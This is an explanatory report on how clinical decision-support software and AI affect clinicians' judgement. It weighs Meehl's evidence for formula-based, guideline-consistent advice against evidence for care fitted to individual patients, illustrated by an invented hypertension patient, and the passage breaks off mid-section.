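# How clinical decision-support AI affects clinicians' judgement and care fitted to the individual patient

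## What decision-support systems do and how their advice reaches a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. The advice may concern a diagnosis, a drug, the day of discharge, or whether an insurer will pay. Most clinicians use it inside the electronic health record, the system where they write notes, read test results and order treatment. *Clinical Decision Support*, from the US government's office for health information technology (ONC), lists what such a system needs to work well: medical knowledge in a form a computer can use, information about the individual patient, and a program that combines the two in time to be useful.

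### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems follow fixed rules written by a programmer, each pairing a condition with an action. For example, if the chart lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders amoxicillin, the system shows a warning. Examples from the training provider CITI Program include drug-interaction alerts, programs that match a patient's record to a guideline, and order sets, ready-made bundles of tests and prescriptions for one illness. Anyone who can see the rule can work out why a warning appeared, but the warning appears for every patient who fits the rule, including those whose doctor has already considered the risk.

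A risk score is a formula that turns facts about a patient into a probability, such as the chance of a heart attack. Its developers take the records of many people, note who later had a heart attack, and adjust the formula until its estimates match what happened. The quantity they train it to predict is called the target. Often they can't measure what they want to know, so they use a measurable substitute, called a proxy. For example, they may use the cost of care in place of the need for it.

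A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can read a clinical note and write advice about it. Doctors can ask it open questions, and the wording of the question affects the answer. CHEST Physician reports an example from Dr Schwartzstein, who teaches with malpractice cases about late or mistaken diagnoses. He gave a model one of these cases and asked for the diagnosis, and it gave the wrong one. When he asked "what else could this be?", the options it listed included the right diagnosis.

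Other programs estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital, which managers can use to plan beds and insurers can use to decide how much care to pay for. Still others review insurance coverage. Many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning the clinician must get their approval before giving a treatment or billing for it. ONC describes a technical standard, Coverage Requirements Discovery, that brings an insurer's rules into the patient's record, so the doctor sees a coverage notice soon after entering an order, possibly on the same screen as clinical advice.

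### From trials to a guideline

Much of the medical knowledge in these systems comes from guidelines, which are published recommendations for a condition, based mostly on average results in groups of patients. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation* (Chehab, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers produce a guideline. The developers put each question in a standard form that specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. They search databases for trials and other studies, extract the data and, where they can, pool the results. They rate the risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. A panel then weighs benefits against harms and writes the recommendation.

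The American guideline for high blood pressure is a good example because its replacement in 2025 shows where choices are made. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association wrote the new version with 11 other societies, using evidence published since February 2015 (ACC, 2025). Brown, Clark and Jones (2026), in *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline*, count 28 clinicians on the writing committee, which Jones chaired. Each recommendation has a grade. Drug treatment for anyone whose blood pressure averages 140/90 or more gets the top grade, while transcendental meditation gets "may be reasonable".

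An average result is a weaker guide to one patient's outcome than it may seem. Suppose that 1,000 people each have an 8.7% chance of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure within ten years, and that a drug lowers that chance by a quarter (a round figure for illustration). About 87 of them would have an event without the drug and about 65 with it, so about 22 people benefit. The other 978 take a pill every day for ten years without it changing whether they have an event, and nobody can tell beforehand who will benefit. Chehab and colleagues add that most guidelines may lack advice for certain populations and leave out other factors specific to the patient.

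Hospitals and researchers often measure how closely clinicians follow a guideline. Guideline concordance is the share of decisions that match what the guideline recommends.

### One patient, from record to decision

Helen is an invented patient of 64. Her measurements come from *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026), which applied the 2017 and 2025 American rules to national survey data on 5,578 adults. She has the average values of the people who qualify for drugs only under the new rules: a blood pressure of 133/76, a body mass index of about 33, no diabetes and no history of heart disease. These averages are rough because the group makes up 0.3% of the weighted sample, perhaps eighteen respondents. The rest of her story is made up. She looks after a husband with dementia who wakes several times a night, and lately she has felt dizzy when she gets out of bed.

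A nurse takes Helen's blood pressure and types it into the record. The hospital set up the record with a field for blood pressure but none for caring duties, so her husband is mentioned only in an old note. His illness is a contextual factor, a circumstance of the patient's life that changes which plan is right. The guideline refers to "average" blood pressure, so the software's developer also had to choose whether to average today's readings, those from the last three visits, or those Helen takes at home. Chehab and colleagues list translating ambiguous guideline wording into computable form among the main difficulties in the field.

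Helen's clinic uses the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which predict a patient's risk of total cardiovascular disease over ten years. Brown and colleagues explain that this includes heart attack, stroke and heart failure. The equations that doctors used before predicted only disease caused by narrowed arteries, which left out heart failure. Neither set of equations predicts falls. The researchers who built the equations chose what to predict, and the guideline committee adopted their choice. Whose needs such choices take into account is a separate dispute.

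**The model.** The new equations use kidney function and statin treatment, among other facts, and can include a measure of deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood. They no longer use race. Helen's ten-year risk is 7.3% on the old equations and 8.7% on the new ones, although nothing about her has changed. The new equations come in several versions, with or without extra laboratory results, and someone at the hospital or the software company has to choose one.

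The **action threshold** is the estimated risk above which a system or guideline recommends acting. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) gives the guideline's threshold as 7.5% for people with blood pressure like Helen's and no other qualifying illness. The 2017 committee had set it at 10% on the old score. In 2017 Helen's doctor would therefore have advised diet and exercise and a fresh reading within three to six months, whereas the recommendation now is to start a drug as well. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance*, by Gulati, Moore and Cibotti-Sun, compares this with the 2024 European guideline, which sets the threshold at a predicted risk of 10% and recommends up to three months of lifestyle changes before any drug. Metlock and colleagues estimate that the American revision added about 523,000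 adults to the group for whom drugs are recommended and removed about 101,000. These adults are a small share of the population, but for a patient near the threshold, its exact value determines which recommendation appears on the doctor's screen.

The hospital and its software supplier decide how advice appears on the screen Helen's doctor uses. They choose whether it appears in a box that she must close before going on or in a quiet line at the side, whether it includes the 8.7% or only "start medication", and whether a prescription is already filled in. Van Kruijsdijk, Pieters and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* that frequent, unspecific notifications lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop attending to them, and that a brief prompt has little room for the trade-offs in a guideline.

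American law also affects how advice is displayed. The Food and Drug Administration explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) which programs are exempt from regulation as medical devices. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, an exempt program must work from medical information and not from images or signals, must support the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and must let the professional review the basis of the advice. A program that gives one specific directive fails this test. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that, since January, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. One example is software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular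 events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the agency would still regulate it as a device. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate.

**The decision.** Helen's doctor can accept the advice, change it, or override it by deciding to act against it. She errs if she follows wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejects right advice (under-reliance). Researchers have tried to measure automation bias, which is accepting a system's output without the scrutiny that would have exposed an error. The hospital also influences her decision through the length of the appointment and whether she must type a reason for an override. The insurer may influence it too. If she would rather order a day-long blood pressure monitor first, she may see a notice that the monitor needs prior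 authorisation.

**The patient's response.** Helen may take the drug, decline it, or stop after a week because she feels unsteady, without telling anyone. At her next visit the nurse will enter a new reading, and the record may contain nothing that explains it.

### Reasoning about the single case

Between reading the prompt and answering it, Helen's doctor forms hypotheses about why her blood pressure is 133. It may be ordinary hypertension or the white-coat effect, a rise that occurs in the clinic and disappears at home. Broken sleep may contribute. Or her adrenal glands may be producing too much of the hormone aldosterone, a condition that Brown and colleagues say accounts for 5–10% of all hypertension, though doctors screen fewer than 2% of eligible patients for it. Software can also influence these first steps of reasoning. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes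 tools that widen what the doctor considers by generating and ranking possible diagnoses.

The doctor also has to notice findings that do not fit. If Helen's readings at home are around 122, the doctor needs to explain the clinic reading before anyone treats it. She also needs to explain Helen's dizziness, which suggests that Helen's blood pressure drops when she stands but is not a straightforward reason to withhold the drug. Brown and colleagues report that the committee recommends better blood pressure control to lower the risk of such drops, and advises checking for symptoms when treatment starts because they can point to an underlying illness. The doctor learns of the dizziness only if she asks or Helen mentions it.

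The decision also depends on Helen's circumstances and wishes. A fall or a stroke would leave her husband without a carer. She might accept a somewhat higher risk over ten years to be steady on her feet at night, or she might fear a stroke more than anything else. Such a decision is called preference-sensitive because the right answer depends on how the patient weighs benefits and burdens, so a more accurate risk score would not settle it.

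The guideline itself includes much of this reasoning. It recommends confirming the diagnosis with readings from outside the clinic and describes who should have the aldosterone test. A prompt that shows only a percentage and a drug leaves both out, so a doctor can follow the prompt and still depart from the guideline it is based on.

### How many clinicians use these tools

The latest large American survey is AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which the American Medical Association questioned 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Of those who answered the question about their practice, 72% named at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Another 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The association combines the two groups and reports 81% "awareness or use". Its press release, AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles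 as confidence in technology grows*, overstates this result by saying that 81% "use AI in their practices". The often-quoted 66% for 2024 is overstated in the same way, and van Kruijsdijk and colleagues still cite it as the share of physicians who use AI regularly.

Much of this use has little to do with advice about a particular patient. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% two years earlier. Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes was at 30%. Assistive diagnosis, the listed use closest to this report's subject, rose from 12% to 17%. Among physicians who considered a given use relevant to their work, 45% were using assistive diagnosis or expected to by the end of 2026, and 41% were using or expected to use tools that predict health risks, gaps in care and treatment outcomes by then. Volunteers reported all of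 these figures about themselves, and because the questions were about AI, they provide little information about older rule-based alerts.

### What people disagree about

Those who value these systems for their consistency argue that doctors treat similar patients differently for no good reason, and that giving everyone the recommended treatment does more good than harm, even if it occasionally doesn't suit a patient. Others hold that good care has to fit the individual. They worry that a doctor who sees an answer first will look less carefully for what doesn't fit, and may in time suffer deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a system's help. A third group thinks the most important decision is made earlier, when the system's target is chosen. They argue that a system trained to predict cost or to follow guidelines closely will fail patients whose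 needs the budget or the guideline leaves out, however carefully the clinician reviews its advice. Evidence could settle part of this disagreement by showing whether clinicians catch wrong advice, whether their skills fade, whether the advice changes when a patient's circumstances change, who gets less care when the target is cost, and whether patients end up in better health.

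## The case for consistent, guideline-based advice

The argument for consistent advice predates clinical decision-support software. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the accuracy of two ways of making predictions about a person. In the clinical method, a professional considers the facts about that person, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl's findings still support the case for software that gives every doctor the same advice.

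### Formulas against experts

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with a formula's for the same people. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well in all of them, once a later critic had corrected the statistics of one study that Meehl had counted in the clinicians' favour.

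One of the medical examples is a 1941 study in which a researcher named Wittman tried to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. She built a 30-item scale from each patient's history and psychiatric examination, and set the items' weights by judgement, based on earlier studies. Some items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions. The hospital's psychiatrists made their forecasts at a conference before treatment began. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had correctly identified 90% and the psychiatrists 52%. Across all 343 patients and all five grades of outcome, the scale was right for about 81% and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that even 45% overstates the psychiatrists' accuracy, because hospital staff also judged how each patient had done.

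*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies, with 617 comparisons, that tested professionals' predictions against those of formulas. The predictions covered diagnosis, prognosis and response to treatment, but also parole violations, success in job training and the bankruptcy of firms. The formula never had information that the professional lacked, and in most studies the professional had more. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the professionals in 6–16%, while in the rest the two were about equal. A difference counted as substantial if it was at least as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Meehl put the professionals' share lower, at no more than 5%, in a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl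 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, but he wrote it before the final analysis came out.

Grove and Meehl add that clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how well they did compared with the formula. They also count ties in the formula's favour because it costs less. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

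A simple formula can match an expert who knows more about the patient because, as Kuncel (2013) concludes from the earlier reviews, people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. A doctor may give a patient's age a lot of weight one day and little the next, and may never learn which weight works better. A formula applies the same weights each time. Clinicians are still needed to notice, for example, that a patient is withdrawn or short of breath, and a formula can use that observation like any other fact.

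A doctor can't know beforehand whether a risky operation will work for a particular patient, so its success and death rates are the best guide available to both of them. Grove and Meehl use this example to answer the common objection that averages don't apply to a unique person. Their patient asks how often the operation works and how many people die of it, and the doctor replies that percentages don't matter because every patient is unique, which few patients would accept as an answer.

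They accept that the objection raises a real difficulty. A person belongs to many groups, and the probability of an outcome differs from group to group. Meehl used himself as an example. His chance of dying within a year, calculated for a white man of 75, rose when he added his damaged heart valve and fell when he added his daily five-mile walk. Each figure was correct for its group. Helen's two risk figures, from the old equations and the new, differ in a similar way. A defender of formulas can say that either figure is better than a guess, but must still choose between them.

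### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone would overrule the formula. Suppose a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but this fact alone is enough to conclude that he won't go. Grove and Meehl take such cases seriously because, although each decisive fact may be rare, there are many different ones, and together they could affect a sizeable group of patients.

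Even so, Meehl thought that professionals see broken legs far too often. The argument concerns yes-or-no predictions, where any difference in accuracy between a doctor and a formula comes from the cases where they disagree. Suppose the formula is right for 750 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor overrules it 100 times and is right in 40 of those cases. The formula was right in the other 60, so her total is 750 − 60 + 40, or 730. In general, if she overrules the formula in a share *d* of cases and is right in a share *q* of those, her accuracy is the formula's accuracy plus *d* × (2*q* − 1). Overruling the formula raises her accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. Since professionals in the comparative studies rarely beat the formula overall, they cannot usually have been right in more than half of the cases where they departed from it.

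People fail to notice this, according to Grove and Meehl, because they remember when they saved a patient from the formula's mistake and forget when they introduced their own. The broken leg is also a misleading model for most exceptions. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. A doctor is often unsure about the fact, what follows from it, or both. If Helen's throat had swollen the last time she took the proposed drug, that would be as clear an exception as the broken leg. Her dizziness is a weaker reason for an exception, since the drug might make it worse or, by controlling her blood pressure, make it better.

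Grove and Meehl point out a gap in this argument themselves. Some of a doctor's disagreements with a formula are deliberate exceptions, but in many other cases she has weighed the same facts inconsistently. Those inconsistencies could worsen her record even if her deliberate exceptions were mostly right. In that case, telling her to stop making exceptions would remove mostly good decisions and leave the inconsistent ones. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised clinicians to recognise that they generally do worse than the formula, and to overrule it only when the reason is very clear.

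The arithmetic also gives every mistake equal weight. Suppose a doctor withholds a recommended drug from ten patients. Her worries are mistaken for nine of them, who would have benefited from it, but the tenth avoids a fatal reaction. She has been less accurate than if she had followed the guideline, but her patients may be better off overall, depending on how much the nine lost by going without the drug.

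### Similar patients, different care

The second argument for consistency is that it makes care fairer as well as more accurate. Unwarranted variation means that similar patients get different care for reasons unrelated to their illness or their wishes. In a classic 1973 study, John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn found that tonsil removal rates in Vermont differed more than tenfold between hospital areas. Differences in children's health are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Patients in such a system get the treatment that local doctors are used to giving, and they usually cannot know that a doctor in the next town would have advised something else.

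Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about care teams in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*. Clinicians sometimes reject a guideline on purpose and sometimes without noticing, and a patient who sees several clinicians may get conflicting plans. Hsu and colleagues argue that standard processes can set a minimum quality of care, and that software could maintain it with less constant supervision than people need. Their article is a viewpoint with little evidence of its own, but it cites a study of 39,849 primary care visits in Nairobi, in which clinicians who had an AI tool checking their work in the background made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

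Guideline-based advice sets a minimum standard, which helps most where care is worst. A tired junior doctor at night may gain a lot from a reminder that adds little for a specialist who already knows the guideline. Defenders of standard advice can therefore accept that an excellent doctor with plenty of time would sometimes do better without it, because their claim is about what happens across all doctors and patients.

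### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals have been testing this idea for decades, mostly with alerts, reminders and order sets that follow fixed rules. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials from 108 studies, with about 1.2 million patients. Its search ended in August 2019, so the results predate large language models.

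On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). For every 100 patients who should have had a test, vaccine or drug, about six more got it. Results varied widely, and in the most successful quarter of the trials the gain ranged from 10 to 62 points. Gains tended to be larger where few patients had been getting the recommended care before, as we would expect if the systems set a floor under care. But most of the variation remained unexplained, so a hospital could not use the average to predict what its own system would achieve.

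Thirty of the trials also reported clinical results, such as whether patients' blood pressure was under control, and the median gain in these was 0.3 percentage points. In an editorial published with the analysis, Sarkar described the systems' performance as disappointing and called for a change of direction. A review of earlier trials, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, had found a similar pattern. Of the 48 trials that measured the process of care, 25 showed an improvement, compared with 11 of the 36 that measured results for patients.

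One reply is that we should expect small effects. Among 1,000 patients with Helen's risk who take the drug in the earlier example, it prevents about 22 events in ten years. If an alert leads doctors to treat 58 more of these patients, it prevents about one event in that time. No ordinary trial could detect that, though it would help many people across a whole country. This explains the lack of visible effects on illness better than why blood pressure control hardly changed.

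Another reply is that many clinicians never used the advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, estimated that clinicians used such systems on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. The confidence interval was wide (23.2% to 47.1%), and only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported use at all. If the estimate is roughly right, the trials measured the effect of installing a system that most people ignore, not the effect of following its advice. But software that clinicians ignore is also a failure, and they may have had good reasons for ignoring it.

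### Language models and guideline recall

Large language models have revived the argument because they can read a whole case and apply a guideline without a programmer writing each rule. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia* (Ucdal, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2025) tested this on dyslipidaemia (unhealthy levels of cholesterol or other fats in the blood). Specialists wrote 30 invented cases with 140 questions, and three cardiologists agreed on the correct answers in advance, using European guidelines. Three models and six doctors then answered the questions. The models' answers matched the guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the three professors, 50% for a specialist and 21–32% for two doctors in training.

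The professors' results also illustrate the variation that worries defenders of guidelines. The three professors assessed the same patients on paper and answered 82%, 69% and 66% of the questions correctly.

The size of the gap is misleading, though. The researchers counted blank answers as failures, and the professors left many questions blank. On the questions they answered, the professors were right about 86% of the time and the models about 94%. The doctors also had to work from memory, without the guideline apps and risk calculators they would use in a clinic, while the guidelines were probably in the models' training data. Ucdal and colleagues warn against taking the result as a sign of better clinical reasoning, because it likely reflects recall of the guideline.

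The paper also questions its own definition of a mistake. Of the professors' 48 wrong answers, 28 set a cholesterol target that differed from the guideline's, often an older and less strict one. The paper suggests that some of these professors may have been considering a patient's frailty or short life expectancy. The scoring could not distinguish such a judgement from outdated knowledge. By contrast, 14 of the models' 25 mistakes were miscalculated risks, and eight of those concerned elderly women.

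The study has other weaknesses. Two of its tables disagree about how many questions the models left blank, and it gives January 2024 as the query date for all three models, although two had not yet been released. The study supports the modest conclusion that language models from that period could reproduce a well-known guideline.

It is also unclear how much of Meehl's argument applies to these models. His formulas did well partly because they always gave the same output for the same input. Ucdal and colleagues ran their models with a setting that adds some randomness, so the same case could get a different answer if it were run again. Wording also matters, since in Schwartzstein's malpractice case a change in the question led to the right diagnosis. A hospital that wants consistent answers from a language model therefore has to test whether the model gives them.

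### Letting the system act alone

Some people go further and argue that if clinicians make a system's advice less accurate by reviewing it, they should not review it for some tasks. Grove and Meehl had already rejected the compromise of using both a formula and human judgement. When a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will fail, the school must still admit him or turn him away. If the committee always has the last word, the school loses the formula's advantage whenever the two disagree.

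Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol applied this reasoning to medicine in *The Robot Doctor Will See You Now*, a February 2025 New York Times essay. They argued that doctors working with AI had often done worse than the AI alone, partly because the doctors gave its advice too little weight. They proposed that software might handle routine cases on its own, such as chest X-rays that are clearly normal, while doctors spend their time on the difficult ones.

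The best-known evidence for this view is a 2024 randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders gave points for the list of possible diagnoses, the findings that supported or contradicted each one, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on the same cases than the doctors without it.

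This result does not show that review makes a system worse, because the doctors never received a finished answer to approve or reject. They had a chat window, no training in how to use it, and limited time, whereas the researchers wrote a careful prompt to test the model alone. A doctor who typed in a narrow question may never have seen the analysis that the model was scored on. Clinicians had also prepared the cases, so a person had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. Goh and colleagues cautioned against reading their trial as support for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

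The models have continued to improve, which strengthens the argument, but later studies have not consistently found that involving a doctor worsens the results. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, choosing tests and managing cases. In a second randomised trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on cases about what to do next for a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In a small simulation by Ucdal and colleagues, with 12 high-risk patients, 92% reached the guideline's cholesterol target when a professor checked the model's draft, compared with 83% for the model alone.

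So the case for removing the doctor depends on the task. It is strongest where the input is complete, such as a single image, and someone can later check the answer. It is much weaker for a patient like Helen, because the software would first need someone to ask her about her nights.

### The guideline's aim and the patient's

The studies Meehl relied on compared each prediction about a person with what later happened to them. Most of the evidence on decision support comes from a different kind of test. Kwan and colleagues mainly counted how many patients received recommended care, and Ucdal and colleagues marked answers against a guideline. Good results on these measures show a benefit to patients only if the guideline is meant to achieve what the patient wants.

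Choosing a treatment always involves a prediction, because the doctor must believe that the treatment will make a good outcome more likely. Grove and Meehl made this point in reply to clinicians who said their job was to change a patient's future, not to predict it. But in a preference-sensitive decision like Helen's, the patient also has to say how much unsteadiness is worth accepting to avoid a stroke.

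In *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025) conclude that it would be undesirable to build systems that cannot depart from guidelines, because guidelines are only recommendations and do not cover every case, including those of many patients with several illnesses.

Defenders of consistent advice can accept this and still keep most of their case. In many decisions, the guideline recommends what nearly every patient would want, such as avoiding amoxicillin for someone with a penicillin allergy. Where patients do differ, a doctor who departs from the guideline because she thinks she knows what her patient would prefer is making another unaided judgement, which may be no more reliable than her others. She could ask the patient instead. Helen would probably say that she wants to avoid a stroke, as the committee assumed,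 but that she also needs to be steady on her feet at three in the morning, which the 8.7% on the screen doesn't measure.

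## The case for fitting care to the individual patient

Evidence-based medicine is the movement that made research results, and the guidelines built on them, the normal basis for treatment. In the BMJ editorial *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) gave its best-known definition, the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in deciding how to care for individual patients. In their account, a doctor combines research with clinical expertise, which includes learning each patient's predicament and preferences and taking them into account. Many later summaries list the patient's preferences as a third part, alongside evidence and expertise.

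Sackett and colleagues also wrote that a doctor has to decide whether a guideline matches the patient's clinical state, predicament and preferences, and therefore whether to apply it. They warned that her practice soon goes out of date without current evidence, but that without expertise it may become "tyrannised by evidence", because even an excellent study may not apply to the person she is treating.

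People who take this position can accept most of what Meehl found about prediction. They claim that a guideline can rest on sound trials that the panel read properly and still be wrong for a particular patient. She may have other illnesses that the panel did not consider, her circumstances may make the plan unworkable, or she may weigh its benefits and burdens differently from the panel.

### Several illnesses at once

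Clinical guidelines usually cover one disease, but many older patients have several. In 1999, 48% of people aged 65 or over in Medicare, the American public insurance programme, had at least three chronic conditions. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) worked out what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline for such a patient.

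The researchers invented a woman of 79 with five conditions of moderate severity: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis (fragile bones) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes breathing difficult. They combined the guideline recommendations for each condition into one plan, keeping it as simple and cheap as they could. Where a guideline left a choice, they picked generic drugs with the fewest daily doses and the least potential for side effects.

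The plan still contained 12 medicines. The woman would take 19 doses a day at five different times, from an inhaler at seven in the morning to another at eleven at night. Without drug insurance she would pay $406 a month. Under the guidelines she would also have 14 other tasks, such as protecting her joints and exercising for half an hour on most days.

Some of the treatments work against each other. Naproxen, the painkiller for her joints, can raise blood pressure and weaken the diuretic she takes to lower it. Combined with her daily aspirin, it also makes bleeding more likely. The most expensive drug on the list, omeprazole, is there to protect her stomach. The exercise advice could also conflict if diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline cautions that some people with advanced nerve damage should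 avoid it.

Researchers mostly test treatments one at a time and often exclude people with several illnesses. Even if each recommendation is right for its own disease, trials therefore provide little evidence about what a twelfth medicine adds for someone who already takes eleven. Boyd and colleagues also read nine guidelines for common chronic diseases, four of which addressed older people with several conditions. Only the diabetes guideline discussed whether a patient would live long enough to benefit from treatment, and none discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan on patients or their carers.

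This exercise shows that the guidelines conflict, but not that patients were harmed. The researchers had to use their own judgement where a guideline was vague, and the guidelines are more than 20 years old, so the same exercise today might not give 12 medicines.

Boyd and colleagues thought that guidelines for combinations of diseases would be unwieldy and based on very little evidence. The nine conditions they reviewed can combine in 84 sets of three and 126 sets of five. Software can check 12 drugs against one another faster than a doctor can, and it can prompt doctors to stop a drug. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* describes a randomised trial of reminders about medicines that make older people more likely to fall or become confused. But when two treatments conflict, someone has to decide whether less pain matters more than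 lower blood pressure, and they can't work that out from a list of the woman's diseases.

Boyd and colleagues worried most about payment. American insurers had begun to pay doctors partly by how many of their eligible patients received recommended care. A doctor who sensibly dropped three of the 12 medicines could then score worse than one who prescribed them all. Patients who could not or should not meet the standards might become "medical hot potatoes" that doctors pass on. Insurers could leave very sick patients out of the calculation, but then doctors would lose the reward for improving those patients' care. A hospital faces the same problem if it judges its software by how often the advice matches guidelines.

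### Circumstances outside the record

Suppose a man with diabetes has kept his blood sugar under control for years, and it is now high. Doctors usually respond by raising the dose or adding a drug. But he may be missing his pills because his employer moved him to the night shift, or forgetting them because of early dementia. Prescribing more pills would then not address the cause. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, call it a contextual error when a plan is inappropriate because the doctor overlooked a relevant circumstance of the patient's life.

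Weiner's team had already studied these errors in research published in 2010, using actors posing as patients. The actors made nearly 400 visits to 111 internal medicine physicians at 14 practices. In every visit the actor dropped two hints, one about a possible medical complication and one about a circumstance such as a lack of transport or a relative to care for. If the doctor asked about a hint, the actor gave a scripted answer, which revealed either a real complication or nothing that mattered, depending on the visit. This let the researchers compare how doctors handled different versions of the same case.

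| What the doctor had to take into account | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Only the standard care for the condition | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A life circumstance | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

The doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about circumstances. They usually had to ask to make a good plan, but asking was not enough, because they sometimes heard the answer and kept their original plan. Prescribing the standard treatment when a patient's circumstances made it unsuitable was an error, but a concordance score could count it as a success.

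These percentages don't measure error rates in ordinary practice, because the study used only four scenarios and the researchers designed every visit to give the doctor an opportunity to go wrong. The gap between 73% and 22% is more informative. It suggests that doctors who know the standard treatment often fail to notice when it won't work. Weiner and colleagues add that, in a separate cost analysis, contextual errors cost more on average than failures to follow the research evidence.

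In the 2013 study, 774 real patients at two clinics for military veterans agreed to carry hidden audio recorders into appointments with 139 doctors in training, who had consented to secret recordings. The researchers searched the records and recordings for warning signs, such as missed appointments, unfilled prescriptions or rising blood pressure, and found 548 in 403 visits. The doctors asked about 32% of these. In 208 cases, either the doctor's question or a remark by the patient revealed a circumstance behind the problem, and in 123 of those the doctor adapted the plan to it.

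The researchers then followed the patients' records for up to nine months. The original problem improved in 68 of 96 cases (71%) where the doctor had adapted the plan, compared with 28 of 61 (46%) where the doctor had not. The people who judged the outcomes did not know what the doctor had done.

A difference of 25 percentage points is large, but it doesn't prove that adapting the plan caused the improvement. Doctors may have adapted their plans mainly when the problem was easy to solve, and those who listened well may have been better doctors in other ways. For half of the 452 patients in a later randomised trial, software showed the doctor the circumstances that the patient had reported before the visit. With the software, doctors asked about circumstances more often and adapted more of their plans, but the patients' problems were no more likely to have resolved six months later. The estimate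 was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

Software that relies on the record can make contextual errors when the record has no field for a circumstance, as with Helen's caring duties. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, give the example of an algorithm that recommends sending a patient home with visits from a physiotherapist, although the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom. The recommendation may be reasonable given the data the algorithm had. Hospitals may fail to notice such mistakes because they judge care mainly from records and patient surveys. Weiner and Schwartz (2014), in *Directly Observed Care*, argue that both sources miss much of what a clinician does during a visit, including how carefully she asks about symptoms.

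### What the patient wants

Two patients with the same illnesses and circumstances may need different treatment because they want different things. Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, use the example of chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer. Suppose that 40% of women die within ten years without it and 35% with it. Two women who both understand the trial results may disagree about whether that five-point reduction is worth months of side effects.

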